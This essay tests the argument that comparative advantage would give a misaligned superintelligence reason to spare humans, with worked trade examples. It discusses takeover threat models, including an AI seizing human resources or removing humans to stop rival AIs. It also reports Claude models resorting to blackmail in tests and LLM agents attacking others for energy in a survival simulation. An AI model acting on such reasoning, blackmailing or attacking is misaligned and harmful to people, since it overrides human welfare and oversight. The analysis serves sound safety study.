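# Would a superintelligence gain from coexisting with humans? The comparative-advantage argument and its limits

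## The claim that a superintelligence would have reason to live alongside humans

A superintelligence is an AI system, or group of systems, far more capable than any human at nearly every task. *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually* (2016) adopts the usual definition, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, of an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in virtually every field of interest. People who worry about such a system mostly worry that it would be misaligned, meaning that its goals would differ from what its makers, or humanity, want. A misaligned AI might care about people a little, or in some distorted way, or, in the strict case, give human welfare no weight at all. The strict case is the hard one, because an AI that cared even slightly about people would have some non-economic reason to spare them.

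An AI of the strict kind can be dangerous without being hostile. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) traces the risk to indifference, and compares a superintelligence that wipes out a city to people who destroy an anthill while building a motorway. The builders want the ground and have nothing against the ants. Two well-known thought experiments also involve machines with no hostility towards humanity. In Bostrom's, an AI exists only to make paperclips. In an earlier one credited to the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, an AI tasked with solving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, turns the whole solar system into a computer to work on it. Humans need food, land, energy and a tolerable climate to stay alive (their upkeep, for short), but an AI pursuing almost any sufficiently large project could use those things for something else.

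Some economists and AI researchers think self-interest would keep a superintelligence from getting rid of humans. Their main argument is based on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even when one of them is better at making everything. If the principle applies, a superintelligence that killed humans would lose what it could have gained by trading with them.

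The strongest version of the claim grants that the AI is misaligned, acquisitive and stronger than humans. Thompson starts from these assumptions in *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) and analyzes the AI's conduct in terms of the incentives it faces. Thompson concludes that such an AI can still have selfish reasons to take only part of what humans produce, and in some conditions to pay for it. *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (2025) instead bases peaceful coexistence on humans and AIs designing shared values together, and offers "no guarantee" of harmony if they fail to. The economic argument would still apply after that failure, so it deserves a careful test. If it is sound, it gives humanity some protection when alignment fails, but if it is flawed, anyone relying on it is less protected than they think.

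### Three versions of the claim

"It would be better off with us around" can mean several things, and people slide between them.

In the trade version of the claim, humans and AIs make deals. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* notes that some people have seen the theory of comparative advantage as "a reason to trust powerful AIs". *AI Alignment through Comparative Advantage*, a proponent's post, takes this idea about as far as anyone. It argues that an AI that wanted human help with its subgoals would have an incentive to find out what people desire and provide it, because it would then have more to trade with, and that progress towards more capable AI is therefore progress towards beneficial AI. One reader replied that an AI is not a fixed-size entity in the way a person is. This reply has force because a worker with limited hours has to leave some jobs to others, and it is much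 less clear that a system able to add copies of itself has to.

Mutual benefit can also arise without a deal. Humans gain from earthworms, which loosen and enrich the soil, and perhaps people would be useful to a superintelligence in the same way, just by carrying on as they are. Kiel Brennan-Marquez's *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* draws on evolutionary biology and game theory to argue that powerful agents often settle into mutualism, avoidance of conflict, or indifference rather than conquest. The mutualism can be very lopsided, as it is between people and bees. But this argument is about agents that all hold real power, which is more than the strong form of the claim grants humans. *The AI apocalypse myth* goes further, claiming that AIs that exterminated humanity would be "committing mass suicide" because they depend on humans to exist. That may well be true of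 an AI that cannot yet maintain its own hardware and power supply, but it fits a superintelligence badly, since a system that outperforms people at nearly every task would presumably learn to do that maintenance too.

Humans might also survive because a superintelligence is indifferent to them and doesn't bother to remove them. *Could advanced AI turn us into eyelash mites?* (Toohey, 2025) reports that the novelist Neal Stephenson, on a panel in New Zealand, compared humanity's future to that of the microscopic mites that live among human eyelashes. *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments*, a catalogue of reasons people give for not worrying, includes a variant in which the AI decides that leaving Earth best serves its goals and never finds the planet's atoms worth coming back for. But pessimists also start from indifference. Eyelash mites survive because no one wants the space they live in,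 whereas people who build a motorway over an ant nest kill the ants, even though they are just as indifferent to them.

*Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, 2025) gives a rough idea of how often people make these arguments. The study used three language models to extract chains of reasoning about AI from transcripts of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-form interview show with many prominent guests from the field. A September 2026 revision sorts the optimistic reasoning about extinction into 38 mechanisms, covering 101 chains. In three of those chains, humans and machines evolve together and need each other. In another, powerful AI still depends on human infrastructure and would die out if civilisation collapsed. Four more chains appeal to indifference. In three of them, AIs protect humanity through curiosity or lack of interest, and in the fourth, beings so different in capability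 would have nothing to fight over. Trade is not among the 38 mechanisms. The most common optimistic mechanism, with ten chains, is that superintelligence is nowhere near.

Podcast guests are not a representative sample, and the models condensed each guest's views before analysing them, which could have removed a passing remark about trade. But the *Taxonomy* also has no entry for trade. Its closest scenario is one in which many rival AIs uphold existing property rights out of self-interest. Most discussion of the trade argument, past and present, seems to be among economists and on the forums where AI safety researchers debate each other.

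### From 2010 to the Krier dispute

In 2010 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel published a critique of the Singularity Institute (since renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), a research group that had been warning about the dangers of advanced AI. In the discussion that followed on the forum LessWrong, one commenter remarked that a sufficiently clever AI ought to understand comparative advantage. This drew two lasting objections. The first was that comparative advantage shows why trading with an inefficient partner is better than ignoring it, but a superintelligence could also convert the partner into something more efficient, so trade would have to benefit it more than conversion would. The second concerned transaction costs, meaning whatever it takes to find, explain, check and enforce a deal. Asking slow-thinking humans to do a job and waiting for the result might take a superintelligence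 more resources than doing the job itself. The defender of the trade argument conceded that the point about trade would be irrelevant if conversion were available.

A few years later, Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy discussed the argument, which they said people sometimes invoke, in their survey of responses to catastrophic AI risk. They objected that it assumes the AI lacks the will or the opportunity to eliminate humans and replace them with a better trading partner. They added that an AI could fully respect everyone's property and still ruin people by talking them into one bad bargain after another.

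By the 2020s the sceptics had a slogan, "we don't trade with ants." Katja Grace, writing for the research group AI Impacts in January 2023, argued that they had the reason wrong. Ants could do a good deal of work that people would pay for, but in Grace's view we don't trade with them because we can't communicate with them. By contrast, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, argued in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024) that an AI would not give up even a sliver of sunlight for Earth's benefit. A follow-up post, *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, argued that the theory of comparative advantage predicts mutual benefit only under certain conditions, one of which is that the stronger party cannot just take what it wants.

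The dispute resumed in late 2025, when Seb Krier, who works on frontier policy at Google DeepMind, released a small web demonstration of comparative advantage. It divided labour between ten humans and ten AIs. Even though the AIs were far better at everything, total output was highest when the humans also worked, at tasks such as making furniture by hand and providing therapy. Critics took this as a claim that humanity would be safe, and objected that the number of AIs would not stay at ten and that a superintelligence would have no use for handmade furniture.

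For much of the exchange, Krier was discussing employment while the critics were discussing extinction. Krier had not claimed that humanity would be safe, and had written under the original post that comparative advantage is not enough to secure human flourishing without other mechanisms. Krier's announcement also referred to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that roughly match people across most kinds of work, rather than to superintelligence. The critics' confusion was partly understandable, because the demonstration included a section on superintelligence.

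### Jobs and survival

The argument about jobs is over whether people will still find paid work once machines can do everything better. The economist Noah Smith has argued that they will, provided that AIs and humans don't compete for the same scarce resources. Everyone in this debate assumes a functioning legal order, in which a worker can turn down an offer and an employer who dislikes the wage cannot seize the worker's house instead. Given those rules, comparative advantage leaves some task that is worth a human's time. The pay may be miserable, as Krier's caveat allows, but the worker can choose whether to take the job.

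The argument about survival cannot take those rules for granted, because assuming that a superintelligence would respect property and honour contracts assumes most of what the argument sets out to prove. Thompson writes that with no third party able to restrain the AI, humans and AI are in "a world of statelessness". In trade theory, each side compares exchange with keeping its own resources and producing for itself (autarky). A superintelligence would also compare exchange with taking what humans have, by force, by fraud, or by pushing them off the land they use. AIs might uphold property law for reasons of their own, as in the rival-AIs scenario, but that claim needs its own defence, and comparative advantage does not supply one.

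Evidence also does not transfer easily between the debates over employment and extinction. Truong and colleagues traced podcast disagreements back to the first causal premise the speakers disputed. About 70 per cent of those splits over employment concerned whether past waves of automation are a reliable guide. The recurring split over extinction was between people who see AI as something engineers design and people who expect it to develop properties that no designer intended. A century of labour statistics has little bearing on that split, though it is relevant to the one over employment.

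### What the survival argument has to show

To get from trade to survival, a defender has to establish four things about a misaligned superintelligence.

- **Wanting.** Humans can supply something the AI values, at a lower cost to it than making the thing itself.
- **Dealing.** The gain is large enough to cover the transaction costs, including the wait for people who think and work very slowly by its standards.
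- **Upkeep.** What humans earn from the trade pays for the food, land, energy and climate that keep them alive.
- **Trading over taking.** The AI does better by paying than by seizing what humans have, or by using the same resources to build a replacement for them.

The trade version needs all four steps, and any of them can fail while the others hold. An AI might want something from humans and find it easy to deal with them, yet pay less for a day's work than a day's food costs. It might also pay well for a century and then find a better use for the farmland. The earthworm version needs no negotiation, but humans must still be useful, worth more to the AI than the resources needed to keep them, and not worth replacing. The indifference version needs neither usefulness nor deals, so it depends entirely on a harsher form of the last step. Because humans have nothing to offer, they survive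 only if what they occupy is never worth the trouble of taking.

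## How comparative advantage works, with numbers

The standard example of comparative advantage comes from the English economist David Ricardo. In *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817), he imagined England and Portugal trading cloth for wine. Making the cloth took 100 men a year's work in England and 90 in Portugal. Making the wine took 120 men in England and 80 in Portugal. Portugal could make either good with fewer men, which economists call an absolute advantage. Ricardo concluded that Portugal should still buy its cloth from England, because it would get more cloth by putting its resources into wine and trading the wine than by making cloth itself.

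If each country supplies itself, England uses 220 men and Portugal 170, or 390 in all. If England makes the cloth for both and Portugal makes the wine for both, they need 200 and 160, or 360, for the same goods. They then trade the spare cloth for the spare wine. England gets its wine with the work of 100 men instead of 120, and Portugal gets its cloth with 80 instead of 90, which frees 20 men in England and 10 in Portugal for other work.

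The parties need not be countries. In a footnote, Ricardo describes two men who can both make shoes and hats. One is better at both, by a fifth at hats and by a third at shoes. Ricardo thought both men would benefit if the better one made only shoes and left the hats to the other. Any hour the better man spends on hats is an hour he can't spend on shoes, where his lead is larger.

The opportunity cost of using time or resources one way is the value of the best alternative given up. A party has a comparative advantage in a good when its opportunity cost of making that good, measured in other goods, is lower than the other party's. Noah Smith warns in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that most people who hear the term for the first time take it to mean being better at something, which is absolute advantage. By definition, a superintelligence would have an absolute advantage in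 nearly everything. It could not have a comparative advantage in everything, because if it gives up less of good A than humans do to make good B, it must give up more of B than they do to make A.

Economists are unusually proud of this result. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam once challenged the economist Paul Samuelson to name a proposition in the social sciences that was both true and non-trivial. Some thirty years later, the only one Samuelson could think of was comparative advantage. Morales Meoqui (2023), who retells the story, thinks economists have misread Ricardo. On this reading, Ricardo used the four numbers to illustrate why the prices of goods traded between countries don't follow the labour that went into them. He wasn't trying to prove a law of comparative advantage, though the arithmetic holds either way.

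Morales Meoqui points out a detail in Ricardo that helps with the AI case. Before giving any figures for Portugal, Ricardo says that England would want to import wine. England only has to compare the cost of making the wine with the cost of buying it. How easily the Portuguese make wine affects that comparison only through the price they ask.

### A human and an AI

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong replaced the two countries with a person and an AI in *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, posted in July 2013. The scarce resource is energy. The person needs 10,000 joules to make either a hamburger or a cat video. The AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video, so it is 2,000 times as efficient as the person at hamburgers and 500 times at videos.

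Suppose a person wants two hamburgers and an AI wants a video. Each can make what they want, or the person can make the video and trade it to the AI for two hamburgers.

| | Wants | Cost of making it alone | Cost with the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | two hamburgers | 20,000 joules | 10,000 joules (one video) |
| AI | one cat video | 20 joules | 10 joules (two hamburgers) |

Each side gives up half as much as it would without the trade, so the AI gains by buying a video from someone 500 times worse than it is at making them.

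The person and the AI would both gain from trading a video for any amount between one and four hamburgers, not just two. A person who makes a video gives up one hamburger, since the two take the same energy to make, so the person gains by selling a video for more than one hamburger. The AI gives up four hamburgers when it makes a video, since the 20 joules it uses could have made four, so it gains by buying a video for less than four.

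| Price of a video | Human's cost per hamburger | AI's cost per video |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hamburger | 10,000 joules (no gain) | 5 joules |
| 1.1 hamburgers | about 9,090 joules | 5.5 joules |
| 2 hamburgers | 5,000 joules | 10 joules |
| 3 hamburgers | about 3,330 joules | 15 joules |
| 4 hamburgers | 2,500 joules | 20 joules (no gain) |

A human and an AI can both gain from trade whenever their relative costs differ. Let H be the human's cost of a video divided by the human's cost of a hamburger, and let A be the same ratio for the AI. Here H is 1 and A is 4. If the price of a video is p hamburgers, a human who sells videos gains when p is greater than H, and an AI that buys them gains when p is less than A. When H is less than A, any price between the two benefits both sides. When H is greater than A, the human makes hamburgers and the AI makes videos, and any price between A and H benefits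 both. If H equals A, no price benefits both.

### Why a huge lead does not remove the gain

If the AI becomes a thousand times more efficient, it needs only 0.005 joules to make a hamburger and 0.02 to make a video. The ratio A is still 4, because both figures fall by the same factor. The same range of prices therefore still benefits both sides, and at a price of two hamburgers per video, the AI still gets a video for half the energy it would need to make one itself.

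After the improvement, the AI still gains two hamburgers on every swap at a price of two hamburgers per video, but they matter a thousand times less to it because its own energy now makes a thousand times as many. Armstrong supposes that the person can make a hundred videos a day. Even at the lowest price the person would accept, the original AI saves 15 joules per video, or 1,500 joules a day, while the improved AI saves 1.5 joules a day. The trade is worthwhile only if dealing with the person, including waiting for answers, uses less energy than the trade saves.

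If the ratios are equal, neither side gains from trade, however large the AI's lead. A commenter on *Will we ever run out of new jobs* gives an example that uses time instead of energy. A person takes one minute to spell-check a document and two minutes to choose the colours for a chart, while an AI takes one microsecond and two microseconds. The AI is 60 million times faster, but both give up two spell-checks for each chart, so neither gains by trading. As the commenter says, there's no reason to expect the ratios to match exactly. An AI built completely differently from a brain will presumably be further ahead at some tasks than at others.

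The whole gain comes from the stronger party's lead being larger at some jobs than at others. A May 2026 article on Econlib, an economics website, explains comparative advantage through a master weaver who is twice as fast as an apprentice. The apprentice winds the bobbins because an hour of the master's time at the loom is worth more. But if the master were exactly twice as fast at both jobs, each of them would give up the same amount of cloth to wind a bobbin, and they would gain nothing by dividing the work this way. The example works only if the master's lead is larger at the loom than at winding. That is probably the intended meaning, since the article adds that only a master could weave at the pace the merchant demanded.

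The gain can also vanish even if the weaker party stays just as productive. Ricardo considers what would happen if England found a better way to make wine. Portugal would lose its export trade, though nothing had changed there, because England would no longer gain by buying. In the hamburger example, suppose the AI gets better only at making videos. When its cost per video has fallen from 20 joules to 6, both sides gain only if a video trades for between 1 and 1.2 hamburgers, and the AI saves at most 1 joule per video. At 5 joules there is no trade. At 4 joules trade becomes possible again, but the person has to switch to making hamburgers. Ricardo saw this possibility too, and wrote that after a large enough improvement the two countries might "exchange employments".

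So a defender of the trade argument can reasonably expect some difference in ratios at any given time. But the difference may be small, and people may not be able to keep selling the same thing for long.

### What the proof takes as given

So far the person and the AI have been choosing between two options, trading and working alone. That choice depends on several assumptions:

- Both parties go on existing whether or not they trade.
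- Each keeps the resources it starts with.
- Each is free to refuse any offer.
- Dealing costs nothing.
- Neither can turn the other's resources into more of itself.

Textbooks also assume constant returns to scale, no side effects on third parties or between the traders, perfect information, and goods that differ only in price, according to a commenter on *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*. Trade between people violates all of these assumptions to some extent and usually survives. The commenter worries that a superintelligence would violate several of them much more severely. For instance, it would know far more than the people it dealt with, and it might find a human-made video too poor to count as the same product.

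The freedom to refuse trade matters more than it seems to. The main post on that page argues that gains from trade make a trader better off than being left alone would. Horses never had the option of being left alone, so the theory never applied to them. The post then imagines a version of Ricardo's story in which a dictator of England conquers Portugal and orders the Portuguese to work. The dictator should still assign cloth and wine according to comparative advantage, because that gets the most out of both countries. Whether the Portuguese are better off depends on what the dictator wants.

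Ricardo openly discussed the last assumption on the list, that labour and capital stay in their own country. Since Portugal makes both goods with less labour, he agreed that making both there would "undoubtedly be advantageous" to English capitalists and to consumers in both countries, if capital and labour could move to Portugal. He thought they mostly stayed put because owners were nervous about money they could not watch over and disliked leaving home to live under foreign laws. Economists later built this immobility into the theory. According to *International Trade*, by Johnson, McKenzie and colleagues, the classical economists thought of a nation as a place that labour and capital move freely within but do not leave.

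A reader of Armstrong's post pointed out that if the person can hand over joules, using them to make videos is wasteful. The person could instead trade the AI 100 joules for three hamburgers. The AI would spend 15 joules on the hamburgers and 20 on a video of its own, and would have 65 left. The person would get three hamburgers for 100 joules instead of using 30,000 to make them. Both would do better than they did by swapping a video for two hamburgers, and any rate between 5 and 10,000 joules per hamburger would leave both better off than working alone.

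This exchange is still voluntary and still benefits both sides, but the person now sells energy instead of work. The AI pays for the energy only because it accepts that the energy belongs to someone else. Workers fare better in one respect in Ricardo's version, because the English workers move to Portugal with the capital and go on making cloth there. In the AI version, the energy moves and the person has no job to follow it to. If an AI can run on human resources, the argument therefore depends much more on the assumption that each party keeps what it has.

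### What follows, and how much

Given all those assumptions, trade leaves each party at least as well off as it would be without trade. If the cost ratios differ and each party wants what the other can make, trade can leave both strictly better off.

Neither party loses, because either could refuse to trade, and this would be true even if their cost ratios were equal. The extra output comes from the difference in ratios, and it would exist even if one side had no choice, as in the case of the dictator of England. If a defender shows only that a superintelligence and humanity have different cost ratios, this establishes that there is something to gain by dividing up the work. To show that humans would get any of that gain, the defender also has to explain why they would be able to refuse.

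Even when they can refuse, the theorem doesn't determine how the gain is divided. John Stuart Mill took up this question in his 1844 essay *Of the Laws of Interchange between Nations*, saying that Ricardo had not gone into it, though Morales Meoqui thinks Ricardo's theory of prices already settled the terms of exchange. Mill's answer, as the economist Charles Bastable gives it in *The Theory of International Values*, is that the price depends on how strongly each side wants what the other is selling, within the limits set by the cost ratios, so the keener buyer gets worse terms. If the person badly needs hamburgers and the AI is only mildly interested in cat videos, the price will probably settle close to one hamburger. At a price of 1.01 the theorem still holds, but the person is only about 1 per cent better off than without trade.

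The blogger charlesd353 makes the same point about pay in *On Comparative Advantage & AGI*, arguing that comparative advantage determines who should do which task to maximise output, but not what anyone earns for it. The example also doesn't show whether the person's share would be enough to live on, because its figures don't include how much the person needs to eat.

The theorem also doesn't compare trading with taking. A commenter on *Comparative advantage and AI*, a post critical of Krier's demonstration, explains that two agents who can each make something the other wants need not lose anything by trading rather than staying isolated. But this doesn't rule out one of them doing even better by killing the other and taking their things. Armstrong thinks the AI in the hamburger example would be in that position, preferring trade to no trade but much preferring to have the person's energy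 for itself.

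## What a superintelligence might want from humans

A superintelligence has no reason to trade with humans unless it wants something they can supply. Critics often object first that the trade argument assumes humans and the AI share interests. In one forum exchange about Krier's demonstration, a critic explained why it would be hard to give a superintelligence empathy for people. A reader replied that this didn't explain why the two sides couldn't trade peacefully without empathy.

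The reader had a point, because "shared interests" can mean that both sides want the same outcome or that each side has something the other values. Trade requires only the second. In Armstrong's example, the AI wants a cat video and the person wants hamburgers, and neither cares whether the other is satisfied. Wanting the same thing can even hinder trade. If both wanted only hamburgers and could make nothing else, they would have little to exchange.

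So an AI that gives human welfare no weight could still buy things from humans. But a defender of the comparative-advantage argument then has to name something the AI would value and that it needs living humans to get.

### Goals and resources

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, so a superintelligence wouldn't necessarily come to appreciate people. This is the usual answer to the idea that superintelligence is benevolence, which *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) lists among the common reasons people give for not worrying. Intelligence here means skill at finding ways to reach a goal, and improving that skill doesn't determine what the goal is, just as a chess program that improves doesn't start to care how its opponent feels.

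The thesis is about which combinations are possible, not which ones AI training will produce, and it doesn't show that a superintelligence would have no use for humans. But it means that nobody can infer from an AI's intelligence alone that it will value human art, advice or company.

A second idea, instrumental convergence, is that many different goals call for the same means, such as energy, raw materials, computing power and staying in operation. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) illustrates this with one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. Both would be satisfied if everything were a red cube, but they are probably rivals if either project might fail for lack of energy.

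Instrumental convergence gives the trade argument some support, because it implies that an AI with almost any large goal will want resources, and humans own a lot of them. But it predicts that the AI will mostly want energy, land and materials, which remain useful after their owners die. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes this point in *But why would the AI kill us?*. He also argues that an indifferent AI can use Earth's energy as well as the Sun's, and would have reason to if the living world contains more energy than it takes to extract. This is his reply to the claim that a superintelligence would ignore Earth because the Sun has so much more energy.

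Grace doubts that all capable AIs would try to acquire so much. The pressure to acquire everything useful applies to systems that consistently maximise some goal, and mainly to those that care about the distant future. A player who cares most about winning a timed chess game shouldn't spend the time gathering resources to invest in better chess. Grace also imagines AIs that behave like someone trying to make Walmart profitable, who draws up business plans but never tries to rebuild the world for Walmart's benefit. Such AIs might trade with people much as companies do now. They would also be much less dangerous, so the survival argument would be less needed.

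### Labour, while it lasts

Labour is the most obvious thing humans could offer a superintelligence. Early on, it would depend on the people who run the power plants, mines and chip factories.

Grace argues that this dependence could be extensive because most human power comes from society, not from individual cleverness. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average person today can order drinks from across the ocean. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with help from the mathematician John von Neumann. Factories also contain knowledge that nobody may have written down. An AI somewhat smarter than any one person would therefore probably get further by selling its work in the human economy than by building a private one.

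This is a good argument about AIs slightly above human level, but it is weaker for a superintelligence. Grace allows for that, saying that an entity would need to be on the scale of a society to achieve what societies achieve. A large group of AIs that shared everything they learned might be on that scale.

A superintelligence would need human workers until robots could do the physical work, including making and repairing other robots. No one knows how long that would take, but the AI would have a strong reason to hurry, since people who control its electricity can switch it off. It would presumably have some of its human workers build the robots. They might be well paid at first, but they would be helping to end the need for human labour.

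Comparative advantage suggests that some demand for human labour could remain even after AI outperforms people at every task, as long as computing power is scarce. Suppose a chip can check a warehouse's stock records in one minute and a person takes an hour. If the person does it, the AI can spend that minute of chip time on work where its advantage over people is even larger, such as designing drugs.

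If a chip does a job *k* times as fast as a person, an hour of human work saves 1/*k* of an hour of chip time. That is a minute when *k* is 60 and 3.6 milliseconds when *k* is a million. Even a tiny saving can be worthwhile if chip time is valuable enough, and a superintelligence might always have a use for more computing power. But as it builds more chips, it will presumably put them to the best uses first, so each additional minute of chip time should be worth less.

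An AI short of computing power would want human workers to free up its chips, but it would also want the electricity and land that humans use, so that it could build and run more chips. Separately, the wage for saving a few milliseconds of chip time might be too low to live on.

### Information and curiosity

People know things that are not on the internet, including, as Grace mentions, what they pick up by copying habits and customs or by learning directly from each other. A superintelligence might want some of this knowledge, which it could get by watching people or asking them. It might also want to study people for their own sake. The British scientist James Lovelock expected this in *Novacene* (2019). *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs* (2020), an extract from the book published in Nautilus, suggests that electronic beings may exhibit collections of live humans, much as Kew Gardens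 in London exhibits plants.

A superintelligence would have more reason to be curious about humans if they are rare. Lovelock thinks humans are the only intelligent species the universe has produced, because an earlier one would have built its own AI and astronomers would have noticed by now. This is speculative, but if it is right, or if a superintelligence thinks it might be, humans are its only sample of how intelligence evolves. An AI that wanted to understand its own origins, or to guess what aliens might be like, would lose its best evidence by destroying them.

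Humans would have difficulty living on the sale of information, though, because a buyer needs to get it only once. An AI that has recorded how a craftsman works, or scanned enough brains, may have no reason to buy more. Some questions would take longer to answer, such as how human societies change over centuries. Even those might require studying only a few thousand people, and the AI's curiosity would not ensure that they were free, comfortable or able to negotiate with it.

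An AI might also enjoy having humans around, with no further purpose. Its interest might then never run out, but the defender is now claiming that the AI values people for their own sake, and would have to explain how it came to do so.

### Keeping options open

Human extinction is hard to undo, so a cautious AI might keep humans in case it needs them later. Let *p* be the chance that it will need living humans, and *L* what it would lose if it needed them and had none. If it cares only about the average outcome, keeping them is worthwhile when it has to give up less than *p* times *L* to do so. If *p* is one in a thousand and *L* is 10 million units of whatever the AI values, it should be willing to give up as many as 10,000 units to keep people alive.

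This may be the best case for a superintelligence with very long plans, since *L* could be enormous and the AI need not know in advance what humans would be for. But *L* can't exceed the resources needed to recreate humans. If the AI could recreate them from stored genomes or brain scans using 100,000 units, and could wait while it did so, keeping them alive as an option would be worth at most 100 units. A more capable AI would presumably need fewer resources to recreate humans, so this reason for sparing them weakens as the AI improves, and it might keep the genomes or scans without keeping the population alive.

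Keeping people alive also carries a risk for the AI. Soares points out that humans who have just built one superintelligence could build another, and that the second could be a real threat to the first. He thinks getting rid of humans would probably be easier than making everything the AI builds robust against whatever they make next. It seems the AI could instead just keep people away from advanced chips, but policing them would take resources beyond those needed to keep them alive.

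### Lovelock's living planet

In *Novacene*, Lovelock predicts an age of "cyborgs", by which he means electronic beings that design and build themselves. He argues that humans need not fear them, because "initially at least" they will need the whole organic world to keep the planet cool. This argument depends on neither human labour nor human knowledge. It builds on the Gaia hypothesis, which Lovelock and the biologist Lynn Margulis developed in the 1970s, and which holds that living things and their surroundings act as a single system that keeps Earth habitable.

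The reasoning starts from the Sun, which has grown brighter since life began. Life has kept Earth cool anyway, largely by storing carbon dioxide from the air in rocks such as chalk and limestone. In *Gaia's Fever*, another extract from the book, Lovelock thinks Earth would now be as hot and dead as Venus if all that carbon dioxide had returned to the air in geologically recent times. Plants also cool their surroundings by evaporating water. The NZ Herald reports Lovelock's example of a conifer that stays cooler this way than a nearby slate roof on a hot day.

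Lovelock expects that if the surface of the oceans warmed to somewhere in the forties Celsius, water vapour would trap more heat and evaporate more water, in a cycle with no natural stopping point. He puts the limit for any kind of life on an ocean planet at 47°C and says that even silicon-based intelligence could not cope beyond it. Computer chips routinely run hotter than that, so the figure makes more sense as a threshold for runaway warming that would destroy machines too than as a limit on electronics.

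Forests and plankton cool the planet, which is an appealing reason for an AI to leave the living world alone. They do this without instructions, so nobody has to strike a deal or explain anything. A newly built AI also could not easily replace cooling on that scale.

But this gives an AI much more reason to protect plants and plankton than people. Lovelock estimates that burning fossil fuels accounts for about half of the rise in carbon dioxide from 180 parts per million 18,000 years ago to around 400. An AI that wanted a cool planet might reasonably want fewer humans on it, or at least fewer who burn fossil fuels.

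The danger is also remote. Earth's average temperature is about 15°C, and Lovelock thinks it is very unlikely to get anywhere near 47°C in the imaginable future. The worry is that an asteroid or a huge volcanic eruption could disable the cooling system when the planet was already warm. For a superintelligence, the living world would mostly be protection against a rare disaster, and it could look for protection that takes fewer resources.

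Powell (2019), in *Cyborgs will replace humans and reshape the world, famed scientist says*, reports Lovelock's suggestion that cyborgs might cover large areas of the planet with mirrors to reflect sunlight. Later they might remake Earth to suit themselves, since they need neither oxygen nor water, and replace trees with silicon equivalents that bear batteries instead of fruit. Lovelock expected that "organic Gaia will probably die" and doubted that the cyborgs would grieve for humans. People who cite *Novacene* as a promise of lasting coexistence omit these predictions. A superintelligence that moved into space, or built structures around the Sun to collect its light, would need Earth's climate even less.

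### Slight kindness

Some people expect a misaligned AI to spare humans because it cares about them a little. This is a claim about the AI's values, and it could be true even if humans had nothing to trade, just as a person might keep an old horse out of affection after it can no longer work.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has argued in exchanges with Soares that AIs may well be at least somewhat nice to people, as people are to animals. He reasons that a mind with many messy preferences has many chances for one of them to be kind. Even a tiny preference would be enough, perhaps a trillionth of the total, and there is hardly any selection pressure against one that small because acting on it uses so few resources.

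Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. If the AI had only the Sun and used a trillionth of its energy to be kind, it would supply about 1/450 of what is needed to keep Earth fully lit. If it had 500 stars like the Sun, a trillionth would be enough. Whether such a small preference would be enough therefore depends on how far the AI expects to spread, and on whether it would accept being slowed down near the start, when the Sun is all it has.

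Soares thinks that getting an AI to care even a tiny bit about humans, and to keep caring as it becomes far more capable and reflects on its values, is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem. Others have suggested that an AI might start with a concept of niceness and rework it into something people wouldn't recognise. It might be fond of humans roughly as people are fond of wolves, but prefer redesigned humans. Christiano accepts that other preferences could outweigh a small amount of kindness. The question is unsettled, and comparative advantage doesn't help answer it.

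Another argument for Christiano's side is that today's models learn from an enormous amount of human writing. People learn their values partly from examples, so a model that learns from human examples may also end up with something close to human concern. Grace compares this to image generators. Someone drawing a face from memory might forget the nose, but a system trained on thousands of photographs almost never does. Similarly, an AI trained on human behaviour may be unlikely to leave out something as basic as caring about others.

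Good behaviour in training does not reassure Soares, who said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that slight deviations in a weak AI can become very large once it is smarter. Human writing is also not all kind. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the AI company Anthropic investigated why its Claude models had resorted to blackmail in tests. It concluded that the original source was internet text portraying AI as evil and bent on self-preservation, and said that newer models no longer behaved this way. If Anthropic is right, what a model inherits from human text depends a good deal on which text it learns from and what its developers do afterwards.

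### What current AI agents do

Researchers have started putting AI agents into small artificial worlds where the agents can share, trade or attack. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) built one on a 30-by-30 grid. Agents used energy at every step and died when they ran out. They could gather energy, give it to others, reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy. The instructions described the world and the available actions but gave the agents no goal.

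In the harshest test, the researchers put two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no energy to gather. They ran it with the ordinary instructions and again with instructions that presented the situation as a game. The table gives the proportion of trials in which an agent attacked or shared.

| Model | Attacked | Shared | Attacked ("game") | Shared ("game") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
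| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 0% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 16.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 83.3% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Some of the attackers were oddly polite. One apologised to its neighbour, explained that it needed energy to survive, and announced the attack.

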